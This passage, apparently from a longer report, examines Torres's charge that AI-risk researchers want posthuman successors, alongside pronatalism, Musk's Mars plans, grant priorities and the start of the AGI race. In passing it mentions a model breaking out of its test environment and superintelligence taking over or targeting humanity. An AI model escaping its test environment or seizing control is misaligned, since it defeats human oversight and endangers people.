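The survey also asked for the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and the typical respondent said 5%. Another group was asked for the chance that this would happen because people couldn't control AI, and their median answer was 10%. The second event is narrower than the first, so it can't be more likely, and the answers evidently depend a good deal on the wording. People who worry about AI may also have been more likely to reply.

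People who work on AI risk are much more pessimistic. In 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent a survey to about 117 of them, and 44 answered. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 30%. That isn't directly comparable with the 5%, because the future could be drastically worse than it could have been even if humanity survives. The respondents were also a small group, and many had chosen their jobs because they were already worried.

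Bensinger didn't ask about a pause, and both surveys are now old. The researchers who answered them hadn't yet seen a model break out of its test environment or do much of the work of building its successor.

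## Do researchers object to superintelligence itself or only to its timing?

Torres accepts that Yudkowsky and Soares want to halt the race, but argues that they want superintelligence too, only later. In Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, a 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Torres writes that the future the two men hope for would end our species just as the disaster they warn about would. The argument has four steps:

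1. Yudkowsky and Soares want people to build superintelligence once researchers know how to control it.
2. They want it because it could bring about a utopia of immortality, uploaded minds and space colonies.
3. Posthumans would populate that utopia, and would sideline ordinary people and finally eliminate them.
4. An uncontrolled superintelligence would therefore end our species, and so would a controlled one.

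Torres makes a similar charge against Musk and Thiel in *Tech Capitalists Don’t Care About Humans. Literally* (2025), but it is more surprising when made against people who campaign to prevent extinction. Good evidence supports the first two steps. The third is harder to establish because it combines a prediction that *Homo sapiens* would disappear with an accusation that its successors would get rid of people. These are separate claims, since a species can disappear without anyone killing its members if they all choose to become something else.

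### Terminal and final extinction

Torres distinguishes terminal extinction, in which our species dies out, from final extinction, in which it dies out and leaves no posthuman descendants. Torres thinks Yudkowsky and Soares care only about final extinction, because they count posthumans as part of "humanity". If so, they can sincerely say that they want humanity to survive while caring little about *Homo sapiens*. Torres considers this a trick on readers, most of whom will assume that "humanity" means their own species.

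| What happens | Terminal extinction? | Final extinction? |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone freely stops having children | Yes | Yes |
| A rogue AI kills everyone and fills space with unfeeling machines | Yes | Yes, unless the machines count as descendants |
| Everyone chooses to become posthuman | Yes | No |
| Posthumans kill everyone who refuses to change | Yes | No |
| Some people become posthuman and others stay as they are | No | No |

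The two terms don't distinguish a world in which everyone chooses to change from one in which posthumans murder those who refuse. To judge whether someone's hopes are sinister, we also need to know how they expect our species to end.

In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (2025), an article in the *Canadian Journal of Bioethics*, Torres distinguishes Going Extinct, the process of dying out, from Being Extinct, the condition that follows. Nearly everyone agrees that Going Extinct would be terrible if it killed people. Philosophers with "further-loss" views think Being Extinct is also bad. Derek Parfit, for example, thought that killing 100% of humanity would be far worse than killing 99%, because it would also destroy everything valuable that later generations might have enjoyed.

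Torres instead holds an "equivalence" view, on which extinction is exactly as bad as the suffering and early deaths it involves. If everyone voluntarily chose not to have children, Torres writes, "the disappearance of our species would not be bad at all". By the same reasoning, it would not be bad if everyone freely became posthuman. Yet in Truthdig, Torres urges readers to value our species "as an end in itself", and an equivalence view gives no obvious reason to do so. Torres's theory provides little basis for objecting to terminal extinction without the accusation that it would involve coercion or killing.

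A third group, "pro-extinctionists", think Being Extinct would be better than continuing to exist, though most oppose killing anyone. Torres notes in a footnote that some further-loss views become pro-extinctionist if "humanity" means only our species. Whether Yudkowsky counts as a pro-extinctionist therefore depends partly on what "humanity" means.

### Did MIRI say it wants superintelligence?

In its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) said under the heading "Shut it Down" that its objective was to persuade major powers to stop frontier AI development worldwide. In a footnote to that heading, MIRI added that "failing to build smarter-than-human systems someday would be tragic", and that it wanted humanity to build them only once we know how to do so safely. Torres quotes the footnote accurately.

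Yudkowsky and Soares take the same position on their book's companion website, writing in *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* that humanity should build artificial superintelligence "someday". They add that the subject is worth addressing but isn't important to the book's core argument.

Torres accuses them of hiding their aims from readers of the book. MIRI's 2024 strategy partly supports this complaint. In it, MIRI promised to give policymakers "the full unvarnished message", and a book that leaves out its authors' hopes for superintelligence falls somewhat short of that. But the same document announced plans for a short popular book and a detailed online reference for the complications the book would have to omit. Publishing those hopes on a website made for the book's readers suggests that they were not trying to hide their aims. Torres is right that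 someone who read only the book could easily miss their long-term aim, but that is a weaker complaint than dishonesty.

The title causes a similar problem. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in his *Book Review*, restates it with its conditions, saying that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence in anything like present circumstances, with anything close to current techniques. Torres thinks most readers will take the title to mean that nobody should ever build one. In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares warn against humanity being "replaced by something bleak", which implies that they might accept a replacement that wasn't bleak, but few readers would notice this implication.

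Torres exaggerates in saying that they want superintelligence "as quickly as possible". According to a footnote in the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, both men believe that people at our present level of intelligence shouldn't attempt to solve the technical problem of controlling it. They would rather enhance human intelligence first, perhaps by uploading minds, and leave the problem to the smarter "(trans)humans" who result.

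The researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues for this plan in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025). He reasons that making people less intelligent would hardly reduce the risk of extinction, and that today's level of intelligence is unlikely to be the safest, so making people more intelligent would probably help. But more intelligent people might also build dangerous AI sooner. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that enhancement can't replace a halt. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, they compare an enhanced human competing with a superintelligence to a cyborg horse, built with 1908 technology, racing a Model T.

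The plan supports Torres's claim that transhumanism is central to their thinking, but it implies a very long wait, since human enhancement has barely begun. During that wait, Torres and Yudkowsky would want much the same thing. They would disagree only if somebody found a way to control a superintelligence.

Torres thinks nobody will ever be able to make superintelligence safe, and so wants a permanent ban. Torres quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who compares guaranteeing the safety of an AI that constantly rewrites itself to building a perpetual motion machine. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the laws of thermodynamics rule out perpetual motion and nobody has proved a similar law about AI. Yudkowsky and Soares say the problem is solvable in principle, though Torres can reasonably ask why they are so sure. A permanent ban would also need enforcing, and Brennan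 points out that Torres has criticised Yudkowsky for being willing to risk war over a treaty but hasn't explained how a moratorium would hold without some threat of force.

### What Yudkowsky told Wolfram and Faggella

Torres bases the claim that our species doesn't matter to Yudkowsky on three conversations. The first is a four-hour discussion between Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram, MLST's *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk* (2024). Yudkowsky told Wolfram that he wasn't worried about being replaced by a better organism, and added, "I'm concerned that the organism won't be better."

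That is strong evidence that Yudkowsky doesn't value *Homo sapiens* simply for being *Homo sapiens*. It doesn't show whether the better organism would develop from people now alive or kill them.

In *Losing the Future*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain what they fear from a worse organism. A chess computer plays brilliantly without enjoying its victories, and they guess that a superintelligence could likewise reshape galaxies without feeling anything. They reason that happiness will be common in the distant future only if whoever controls that future wants happiness for its own sake. They think the chance that a superintelligence will care about consciousness is significantly less than 50%, and the chance that it will care about happy experiences is even lower.

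The second conversation, The Trajectory's *Human Augmentation as a Safer AGI Pathway*, came out on 24 January 2025. The host, Daniel Faggella, is interested in what would make AI a "worthy successor" to humanity, and Torres calls him an outright extinctionist. Yudkowsky imagined a case in which sacrificing all of humanity was the only way, and a reliable way, to create superintelligences who cared about each other, were aware of the world and were having fun. In that case, he said, "I would ultimately make that trade-off."

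Torres also reports Yudkowsky's next point, that this isn't "the trade-off we are faced with". That belief greatly affects what Yudkowsky would do. He sees no need to choose between keeping people alive and making a good distant future likelier, because he thinks refusing to build superintelligence for now is the best way to do both. It has less bearing on what he values. If he would make the sacrifice in the imaginary case, he does rank a good enough future above the lives of everyone on Earth, and Torres is right to find that shocking.

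The answer is also hard to reconcile with the website, where he and Soares call wiping out humanity "a grotesque tragedy in its own right" and compare killing everyone who obstructs one's vision of the future to the behaviour of a supervillain. Perhaps the word "reliable" explains the difference. In a 2008 essay, Yudkowsky argued that people should distrust themselves when they conclude that the greater good requires a terrible act, because we evolved to find noble excuses for seizing power. On that view, no real person could be confident enough to make the sacrifice. This is somewhat reassuring, but like Bankman-Fried's reasons for not stealing, it depends on people continuing to doubt their own judgement.

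The most quoted line, about clearing "all the humans off the Earth" and leaving it as a park, comes from the third conversation, a 2023 question-and-answer session with the podcast Bankless. Yudkowsky imagined the happy future there as "beings of light" having fun in a vast computer powered by the Sun. Torres's version omits two remarks in the *Transcript*. Yudkowsky said that some of his friends strongly disagreed with him on this point, and he suggested maintaining the Sun "so that the earth is still a park after" the Sun would otherwise have swollen or dimmed.

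With these words restored, the passage reads like a plan for a nature reserve, made by people who have moved somewhere they like better, and not like a plan for murder. But Yudkowsky didn't say what would happen to anyone who wanted to stay. He also claimed that everyone who had been in the field for a long time was fighting for this future. Torres treats that claim as important evidence, but Yudkowsky's mention of friends who disagree undermines it.

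Yudkowsky made all three remarks. Torres also attributes the resulting worldview to Soares, but the best evidence of Soares's views is his writing with Yudkowsky, which is much more protective of people now alive.

### Who really welcomes replacement?

Some AI researchers would accept outcomes that Yudkowsky rejects. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, asked an audience to imagine that AI systems took over and killed us all, and then asked, "is it so bad?" Yudkowsky and Soares quote him on the website as an example of the view they reject. The Algorithmic Bridge quotes a passage in which Sutton called succession to AI inevitable and said it "need not be viewed as bad in any way".

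They also cite a New York Times account of an argument between Musk and Google co-founder Larry Page. Page reportedly predicted that people would merge with machines, and that different kinds of intelligence would then compete until the best one won. When Musk objected that the machines would destroy humanity, Page called him a "specieist", someone who unfairly favours humans over digital life.

*AI Successors Worth Creating?*, a philosophical commentary, traces the idea of AI as a worthy successor to humanity to the roboticist Hans Moravec in 1988 and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky in 1994. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel offers a more cautious version in *Humble Superintelligence* (2026), suggesting that superintelligent AIs might themselves preserve much of what is worth preserving in humanity, and so count as our "worthy descendants". He still thinks there is a significant chance that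 superintelligence would cause our extinction, and wants people to design it to be humble and cautious.

Yudkowsky agrees with Sutton and Page that minds needn't be human to matter, but disagrees that any sufficiently clever machine would be a good successor. This factual disagreement has major practical consequences, because Yudkowsky's view gives strong reason to stop AI development, while Sutton's gives no reason even to slow it.

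### Would anyone have to die?

Brennan told Religion News Service that Yudkowsky is profoundly "anti-death", and Yudkowsky's fiction supports that description. *Varieties of Doom* quotes a passage from his Harry Potter novel in which humanity's descendants, spread among the stars, will "weep to hear that such a thing as Death had ever once existed". Someone with this view would probably not welcome a future that began with eight billion deaths, unless he thought it was the only route to something better.

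However, the people in that passage are "descendants", so it doesn't show that Yudkowsky wants them to be human. He probably thinks the best outcome is for people now alive to survive and gradually become something greater. He would see that change as growing up, while Torres counts it as the end of our species.

Suppose everyone on Earth freely chose to upload their minds. If they survived, our species would have ended without any deaths, and on Torres's equivalence view nothing bad need have happened. If uploading killed them, eight billion people would have unintentionally ended their own lives.

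Philosophers have good arguments both for and against the view that a person would survive being uploaded. If a surgeon replaced your neurons one at a time with artificial parts that did the same job, you would notice nothing, and it would be hard to say when you had died. But if a machine scanned your brain and made a digital copy while leaving you unharmed, and the operator then proposed to kill you, the copy's survival would probably not console you. Uploading might resemble either case, depending on how it worked. That uncertainty is a strong reason not to rush anyone into uploading, and an even stronger reason not to make it compulsory.

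In the Bankless session, Yudkowsky accepted there was a case for letting existing people choose eternal youth without brain upgrades. But he had "basic moral questions" about whether it would be ethical to have a human child if a transhuman child was an option, and compared doing so to deliberately having a "very crippled" child.

Torres's charge of eugenics is most persuasive here, because eugenics was always about which kinds of people ought to be born. Yudkowsky proposed no law and said nothing about sterilising anyone, but if parents came to think that having an ordinary child was wrong, very few ordinary humans would eventually remain, apart from those who had chosen to stay young forever. Those who remained would live among far more powerful beings. On the website, Yudkowsky and Soares hope that humans or their descendants will coexist with strange new civilisations, but they don't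 explain what would protect the humans.

### Other researchers hope for different futures

Bostrom has moved furthest from the call for a halt. In the simplest calculation in his 2026 paper on timing, people now alive have about 40 years left on average, but could expect about 1,400 if a superintelligence cured ageing. If *p* is the chance that it kills everyone, building it increases their life expectancy when

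(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *p* below about 97%. The result assumes that the choice is between building it now and never building it. Once Bostrom allows for safety research that lowers the risk over time, some delay becomes worthwhile. In many of his scenarios it is best to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it.

Torres's claim about timing therefore fits Bostrom better than Yudkowsky. The replacement claim fits Bostrom badly, because the calculation counts only benefits to people who already exist. In a 2008 essay, "Why I Want to Be a Posthuman When I Grow Up", he argued that becoming posthuman could be good for the person who changed, and that someone who changed gradually might remain the same person. His 2024 book *Deep Utopia* imagines people living in a "solved world", where technology has dealt with every practical problem,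 and asks what they would do all day and whether their lives could still have meaning.

Ord and MacAskill are much less specific about the future they want. In *The Precipice*, Ord uses "humanity" to include any new moral agents we might create, so Torres is right that Ord means the word broadly. Ord also suggests that preserving humanity forever as it is now might squander much of its potential. But he first recommends a "long reflection", in which people, once safe from catastrophe, would take as long as they needed to work out what kind of future was worth having, and they could decide to remain human.

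MacAskill similarly argues in *What We Owe the Future* for keeping humanity's options open, because any values we made permanent today would probably contain serious mistakes. The online essay *Unpicking Extinction* makes a related argument for putting off extinction of any kind, because it can't be reversed and people who wait can still change their minds.

Torres nevertheless suspects MacAskill of doubting whether biological life belongs in utopia. *They might turn me into a luddite at this rate* (2023) reproduces a passage in which Torres quotes MacAskill's view that wild animals' lives may be worse than nothing on average, which MacAskill calls "plausible (though uncertain)". Cowen's question to MacAskill about destroying nature was based on the same idea. That view concerns the suffering of animals that starve or get eaten, and does not show whether MacAskill wants people replaced.

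Russell and Bengio can make their case without mentioning posthumans. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell describes the "gorilla problem". The ancestors of gorillas gave rise to the ancestors of humans, and gorillas now survive only if we let them. He doesn't want humans to end up in the same position. He proposes machines that try to satisfy human preferences but remain uncertain what those preferences are, which gives them a reason to ask permission and let people switch them off. If people preferred to stay human, such a machine should help them do so.

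Bengio's plan to develop what he calls "Scientist AI" does not require creating a species to succeed humans. He founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop this AI, which would explain and predict things without pursuing goals of its own.

Both men signed the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until the public wants it and scientists agree that it is safe. In that limited sense they too object to its timing, as does anyone who would accept the technology once it passed a strict enough test. So wanting superintelligence eventually is poor evidence of wanting posthumans, let alone of wanting to get rid of people.

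### Which researchers fit the claim?

| Person | Would accept superintelligence eventually? | Would accept the end of *Homo sapiens* if good successors remained? | Wants people now alive replaced? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Yes, after a long halt | Yes | Not in any situation he thinks real |
| Soares | Yes, after a long halt | Probably | No |
| Bostrom | Yes, after a short delay at most in many scenarios | Probably | No, he hopes they will live far longer |
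| Ord | Leaves long-run aims open | Probably, after long reflection | No |
| MacAskill | Leaves long-run aims open | Unclear | No |
| Russell | Yes, if people could control it | No evidence | No |
| Bengio | Yes, if it were safe and the public agreed | No evidence | No |
| Sutton | Yes, and thinks it inevitable | Yes | Says it might not be so bad |

Torres's claim about timing is true of Yudkowsky, Soares and Bostrom, although Yudkowsky and Soares want such a long delay that calling it a matter of timing is rather misleading. The claim that researchers would accept the end of *Homo sapiens* is well supported for Yudkowsky and plausible for Soares, Bostrom and Ord. The accusation that researchers want living people replaced is wrong about what all four are working towards, though Yudkowsky's answer to Faggella shows that he wouldn't rule it out in every imaginable case. The accusation is closest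 to the truth for Sutton, who isn't campaigning against extinction.

For many other researchers there is no evidence either way. Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and Hubinger's decision to stay there don't show whether either man wants his descendants to be human.

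## Do existential-risk researchers care about birth rates and Mars as Musk does?

Musk wants people to have more children so that civilisation doesn't collapse, and he wants a city on Mars in case something destroys life on Earth. Some existential-risk researchers also worry about falling birth rates, and many hope that people will one day live on other worlds. But they seldom treat raising birth rates or settling other worlds as an urgent way to prevent extinction, and they give much more attention to AI and pandemics.

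### Musk's warnings about population

Musk is the best-known pronatalist, someone who thinks people should have more children and that falling birth rates are a serious threat. In December 2021 he predicted that civilisation would "crumble" unless people had more children, Fortune (2021) reported. The following August he called population collapse "a much bigger risk to civilization than global warming", in a post quoted by Fortune (2022). In another post, quoted in Green Matters' *Is There Really an Underpopulation Crisis?*, he connected birth rates to Mars, writing "Population of Mars is still zero people!"

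His language has since become stronger. In December 2024 he warned that Singapore and many other countries were "going extinct". In August 2026 he responded to Singapore's latest measures to encourage births with "Humans are disappearing", according to AsiaOne's *Elon Musk weighs in again after warning Singapore was 'going extinct'* (2026). Singapore's fertility rate, the number of children an average woman would have at current birth rates, is 0.87, below the level of about 2.1 that a population needs to replace itself.

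At that rate, and without immigration, each generation of Singaporeans would be less than half the size of the last. But even if the whole world had Singapore's fertility rate permanently, extinction would take centuries. After 15 generations, or about 450 years, today's eight billion people would have dwindled to

8,000,000,000 × (0.87 ÷ 2.1)<sup>15</sup> ≈ 15,000 people.

Musk is right that very low birth rates would eventually lead to extinction if they continued, but he gives a misleading impression of how soon that would happen. The world's fertility rate is still slightly above two, and the United Nations expects the population to keep growing until about the 2080s.

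### Other reasons to worry about a shrinking population

MacAskill worries more about stagnation than about depopulation. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he argues that long-run economic growth depends on new ideas, which are getting harder to find, so keeping progress at the same speed requires more and more researchers. If the population shrinks, the number of researchers will eventually shrink too.

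A long period without progress could be dangerous, because humanity might get stuck at a point where it knows how to engineer a terrible pandemic but not how to stop one. If the risk of catastrophe in that period were 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving a thousand years of it would be 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 37%. MacAskill thinks a larger population is valuable partly because it would help humanity get through the dangerous period faster.

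MacAskill thinks having children and raising them well can be a good way to improve the world, but he calls it a personal decision and opposes restrictions on contraception or abortion. He also accepts that AI might do the work of the researchers a smaller population would lack. Low birth rates would then threaten progress much less, though AI brings its own dangers.

The economists Dean Spears and Michael Geruso make a broader case in *After the Spike* (2025). The title refers to a graph of the world's population, which shoots up to about ten billion and then falls almost as steeply. They don't expect the fall to stop by itself, and they give the best reply to anyone who assumes that birth rates will recover in time: no country whose lifetime birth rate had dropped below 1.9 had ever returned to replacement level.

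Spears and Geruso argue that people benefit from one another's discoveries, and that a larger society can support things only a few people need, such as treatments for rare diseases. They also think it is good for people to exist if their lives are worth living. Unlike Musk, they don't use population decline to play down climate change. They say the decline will come too late to help the climate, because emissions have to fall within decades.

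They want the population to stabilise rather than grow without limit, and they admit that nobody has found a reliable way to raise birth rates. They would like parenting to be easier and men to do more of it. They reject coercion and cite Romania as a warning. Its dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu, banned most abortions in 1966. Births soared but soon fell again, and many women died from unsafe abortions.

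### Bostrom's 2002 passage on intelligence and fertility

Critics link pronatalism to existential-risk research partly through a passage on "dysgenic" pressures in Bostrom's 2002 paper, *Existential Risks*. Bostrom suggested that an advanced society might need enough "intellectually talented individuals", and that in some places such people seemed to have fewer children. If this continued long enough, he wrote, humans might evolve into "a less brainy but more fertile species".

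This is almost the opposite of Musk's warning about Singapore. Musk fears there will be too few people, whereas Bostrom imagined descendants who had plenty of children but weren't clever enough to run a civilisation. Bostrom also gave three reasons to discount the danger: IQ scores had risen dramatically over the previous century, parents would soon be able to choose genes associated with intelligence and health, and human evolution was probably too slow to matter before other developments made the issue irrelevant.

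He classed the scenario as a "crunch", in which humanity survives but never reaches its potential, and thought crunches much less likely than sudden extinction. His policy recommendations included tracking asteroids, preparing for pandemics and reducing the risk of nuclear war, but nothing about raising birth rates or settling other planets.

Bostrom discounted the danger, but his reasons don't answer the critics' complaint. He still treated clever people's children as a resource that civilisation might run short of, much as Galton did, and one of his reassurances was that parents could select their children's genes, which Gebru and Torres regard as second-wave eugenics. The passage is reasonable evidence about Bostrom's attitudes in 2002, but poor evidence that he considered fertility a priority and even weaker evidence that other researchers did.

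Musk made a similar point to his biographer Ashlee Vance, whose book came out in 2015. He said smart people should have at least enough children to replace themselves, but added that he didn't mean only smart people should have children.

### The gifts from Musk and Tallinn

The Musk Foundation gave $10 million to the University of Texas at Austin in 2021, one of its largest donations, according to NDTV's *Elon Musk's Foundation Made One Of Its Biggest Ever Donations* (2023). In its tax filings, the foundation said only that the money was to "support research programs". The College Fix's *Research from the funded group supports Musk’s concerns over declining fertility* reports that Bloomberg used interviews and academic documents to link the money to the university's Population Wellbeing Initiative, a network of economists and demographers. The university declined to comment, citing Texas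 law on donors' privacy.

Musk also funded a two-day conference for the initiative in October 2022, but the organisers didn't at first disclose his involvement, according to *Elon Musk reportedly donated $10M to a fertility research project* (2023). When a Twitter user praised the larger gift as a sign that he cared about his species, Musk replied, "I care very much", Benzinga reported.

Spears, who co-wrote *After the Spike*, leads the initiative, a research group that Musk has funded. The organisers should have disclosed who was paying for their conference, and readers of the book have good reason to want to know about the connection. But Spears and Geruso disagree with Musk about climate change and don't tend to predict extinctions as he does, so they support his views only in part.

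Tallinn's grant is stronger evidence for the critics, because it went to campaigners for higher birth rates. In the second half of 2022 he gave $482,000 to Pronatalist.org, a group founded by Malcolm and Simone Collins. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022) lists the grant and explains how Tallinn and six advisers chose the recipients, but gives no reason for this choice. The advisers estimated how much good extra money would do at each organisation, and Tallinn decided how much weight to give each adviser and could adjust the final amounts.

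A major funder of existential-risk research paid for pronatalist advocacy. The process favours projects that at least one adviser is excited about, so the grant doesn't show that all six advisers were pronatalists. None of them publicly disowned it, though any of them could have.

### Mars as a backup for civilisation

Musk's company SpaceX made the case for Mars to investors in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (June 2026). It warned that living on one planet "exposes humanity to existential threats", promised "species-level redundancy", and added, "We do not want humans to have the same fate as dinosaurs." City AM's *SpaceX IPO prospectus is notably vague on Musk’s long-term ambitions* quotes another passage, which describes our reliance on Earth as "a single point of failure".

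Fortune (2026) reports that SpaceX has linked some of Musk's pay to a permanent Martian colony of at least a million people. This gives him a financial reason to promote the project, but it also suggests he is serious about it, since a small outpost wouldn't meet the condition.

Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, supports space settlement mainly to give humanity room to grow, whereas Musk also wants insurance against extinction. When Bezos presented his plans for the rocket company Blue Origin in 2019, he imagined a trillion people living in enormous rotating habitats, including a thousand Mozarts and a thousand Einsteins.

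The value of the insurance depends on whether the same disaster would destroy both planets:

chance of losing both = chance of losing Earth × chance of losing Mars if Earth is lost

If an asteroid hit Earth, a self-sufficient city on Mars would probably survive. A hostile superintelligence would have every reason to target both planets, so the city would almost certainly not survive that. Ord argues in *The Precipice* (2020) that disease, war, tyranny and bad values could all spread between planets, and that an AI with the wrong goals would almost certainly do so.

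Ord also estimated how likely each danger was to cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) reports his estimates for nuclear war and climate change, and the others come from his book. The last column is about a city that could already survive without Earth.

| Danger | Ord's estimate | How much would Mars help? |
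|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet | 1 in 1,000,000 | Almost completely |
| Supervolcano | 1 in 10,000 | Almost completely |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | A great deal, unless the war spread |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | A great deal |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 30 | Perhaps a good deal, with strict quarantine |
| AI with the wrong goals | 1 in 10 | Very little |

If Mars removed the first four dangers entirely, the total risk would fall by about 0.21 percentage points. Cutting the risk from AI by about a fiftieth would have the same effect. By Ord's numbers, Musk would have a better argument for Mars if he emphasized pandemics over asteroids. The journey takes months, long enough for many infections to become apparent, and halving the risk from engineered pandemics would lower the total by about 1.7 percentage points. Ord's numbers are only informed guesses, but his estimate for AI is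 100,000 times his estimate for asteroids and comets, so AI would still be the greater danger even if he were wrong by a factor of thousands.

Vanity Fair reported in 2017 that Musk had told Hassabis that people would need Mars as a refuge if AI turned against them. Hassabis replied that the AI would follow them there.

### When could a Martian city survive alone?

A space colony that depends on deliveries from Earth can't ensure that humanity would survive a catastrophe there. *A Lunar Backup Record of Humanity* (2022), a proposal to store human knowledge on the Moon, accepts that recovery from a catastrophe would depend on how self-sufficient the settlements were. In *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, the physicist Turyshev (2026) estimates that a settlement of a thousand people, growing by 1% a year, would need about 1.8 tonnes of replacement and additional equipment per resident every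 year. Local factories could make much of it, but they would need spare parts too.

Birth rates would be a problem on Mars too. Turyshev finds that nobody knows whether people could have healthy pregnancies, grow up normally and then have children of their own in Martian gravity, which is 38% of Earth's. In one set of experiments, the lowest gravity that preserved certain muscle functions in mice was 67% of Earth's, though he doesn't treat this as a limit for humans. He thinks a first expedition to Mars within 10 to 20 years is possible but optimistic, and writes that the completion of an independent settlement "cannot yet be dated".

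The delay reduces the value of the insurance. In Turyshev's example, there is a 1% chance that everyone on Earth will die within a century, spread evenly over that period. A colony is useless for the first 30 years, then has a 90% chance of surviving the loss of Earth. It lowers the chance of total extinction by about

1% × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63%,

or 0.63 percentage points. These numbers are illustrations, not forecasts, and a longer delay would reduce the benefit further.

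Turyshev also compares a colony with safety measures on Earth. In 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit, so deflecting an asteroid is an alternative to evacuation. Protected stores of food could help people survive a volcanic winter on Earth, which already has air, water and normal gravity. If such measures reduced the risk of extinction as much as a Mars colony would, and cost less, the colony would have no advantage as insurance. People might still want to go to Mars for science or adventure, which seem to me better reasons for going soon.

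### Could settling space make extinction more likely?

Some longtermists need humanity to become safer eventually, and they hope that spreading through space will help. The philosopher David Thorstad has explained why. If the risk of extinction stayed at one in six every century, humanity could expect to survive only

(1 − 1/6) ÷ 1/6 = 5

more centuries on average. Preventing extinction this century would then do far less good than longtermists suppose, because another disaster would probably follow soon. Their largest estimates of the future's value require the risk to fall and stay low, but Thorstad doubts that space settlement will happen soon enough to bring that about.

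Others think colonising space would increase the danger. In "Space Colonization and Suffering Risks" (2018), Torres argued that settlers on different worlds would develop different bodies, beliefs and weapons, and that no government could keep the peace over such distances. Each civilisation might then attack first out of fear of the others. A reply published in 2019 defended space colonisation as "the only long-term option for humanity".

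Both could be right. Earth will probably remain habitable for about another billion years as the Sun ages, so people may eventually have to leave but have no reason to hurry. They could spend the first few thousand years working out how to prevent wars between worlds.

Bostrom raised a related problem in 2002. In a race to colonise the galaxy, those who used all their resources to send out more spacecraft might outcompete those who used some for anything worth having. He thought such a race could be impossible to stop. Daniel Deudney, a political scientist, gives a nearer example in *Dark Skies* (2020): people who can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it. A critical review of the book on Centauri Dreams, also titled *Dark Skies* (2020), replies that enhanced humans and nanotechnology, which also worry Deudney, will arrive whether or not people settle space. That is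 a good reply to his worry about those technologies, but it doesn't address the danger from asteroids.

Researchers disagree about the very long run too. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) argues that a species becomes safer as it spreads, and that reaching another star would end the danger of extinction from a war between planets. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026) argues the opposite, because astronomers can predict most astronomical disasters but nobody can predict what a separated civilisation will become. Neither argument gives much reason to support or oppose a single town on Mars that still needs supplies from Earth.

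### Where the money goes

Grants show priorities better than isolated quotations do. Tallinn's 2022 round contained 28 listed grants totaling about $9.5 million. The first row below counts only the six grants that clearly went to AI safety, so it probably understates AI safety's share.

| Purpose | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | $3,801,000 | 40% |
| Pronatalist.org | $482,000 | 5% |
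| Feeding people after global disasters | $427,000 | 4% |
| Settling Mars or other worlds | None | 0% |
| Twenty other grants | $4,839,000 | 51% |

Pronatalism was a small but not trivial part of the round. The grant was the sixth-largest of the 28, and exceeded the one to the group that studies how to feed everyone after a nuclear war or a huge volcanic eruption. AI has continued to attract much larger sums. The fund's 2025 grants, as copied by Longterm Wiki, include $1,535,000 and another $500,000 for the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that publishes forecasts about AI.

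Effective altruists as a whole have shown less interest in births than Tallinn did that year. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours estimated that donors connected to the movement gave about $416 million in 2019. Around $40 million went to reducing risks from AI, a similar amount to preventing pandemics, and about $11 million to other global catastrophic risks, a category that would include nuclear war. Global health received far more than any of these, and neither birth rates nor space settlement had a category. In its rankings of the world's problems, 80,000 Hours has long placed AI, pandemics and war between great powers near the top. It has discussed space mainly as a question of how countries should agree on rules before claiming other worlds.

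Musk's charitable giving looks more evenly divided. His $10 million gift to the University of Texas was about as large as his donations to the Future of Life Institute. But in the first three months of 2026, his company SpaceX spent $7.7 billion on buildings and equipment for AI, more than seven times as much as for its rocket and spacecraft business. It also funds Starship, the rocket meant to reach Mars, through a separate research budget of about $3 billion in 2025.

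SpaceX argues that AI will help people reach Mars sooner. But if Ord is roughly right about the risks, a city on Mars would offer the least protection from AI, the technology in which the company is investing most heavily.

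## How far did existential-risk researchers and their funders cause the AGI race?

People who feared extinction helped start the AGI race, but large technology companies and their investors now pay for nearly all of it. Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to their first major investor, Musk co-founded OpenAI partly out of fear, and donors with ties to effective altruism led Anthropic's first two funding rounds. Within a few years, all three companies needed far more money than philanthropists were giving them.

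In the summary of the encyclopedia entry, Torres refers to ideologies that have "inspired, launched, sustained, and accelerated" the race. Each of these four claims needs separate evidence, because a book can inspire a founder who would have started the company anyway, and an investment can launch a company without sustaining it for long.

Some of the best evidence comes from the private emails of OpenAI's founders, many of which became public through Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its founding purpose as a nonprofit. The emails are better evidence of motives than testimony given ten years later, although Altman was trying to recruit Musk and may have written what he thought Musk wanted to hear. In May 2026, a jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The Next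 Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* points out that the court therefore never ruled on whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission.

### DeepMind's first investor

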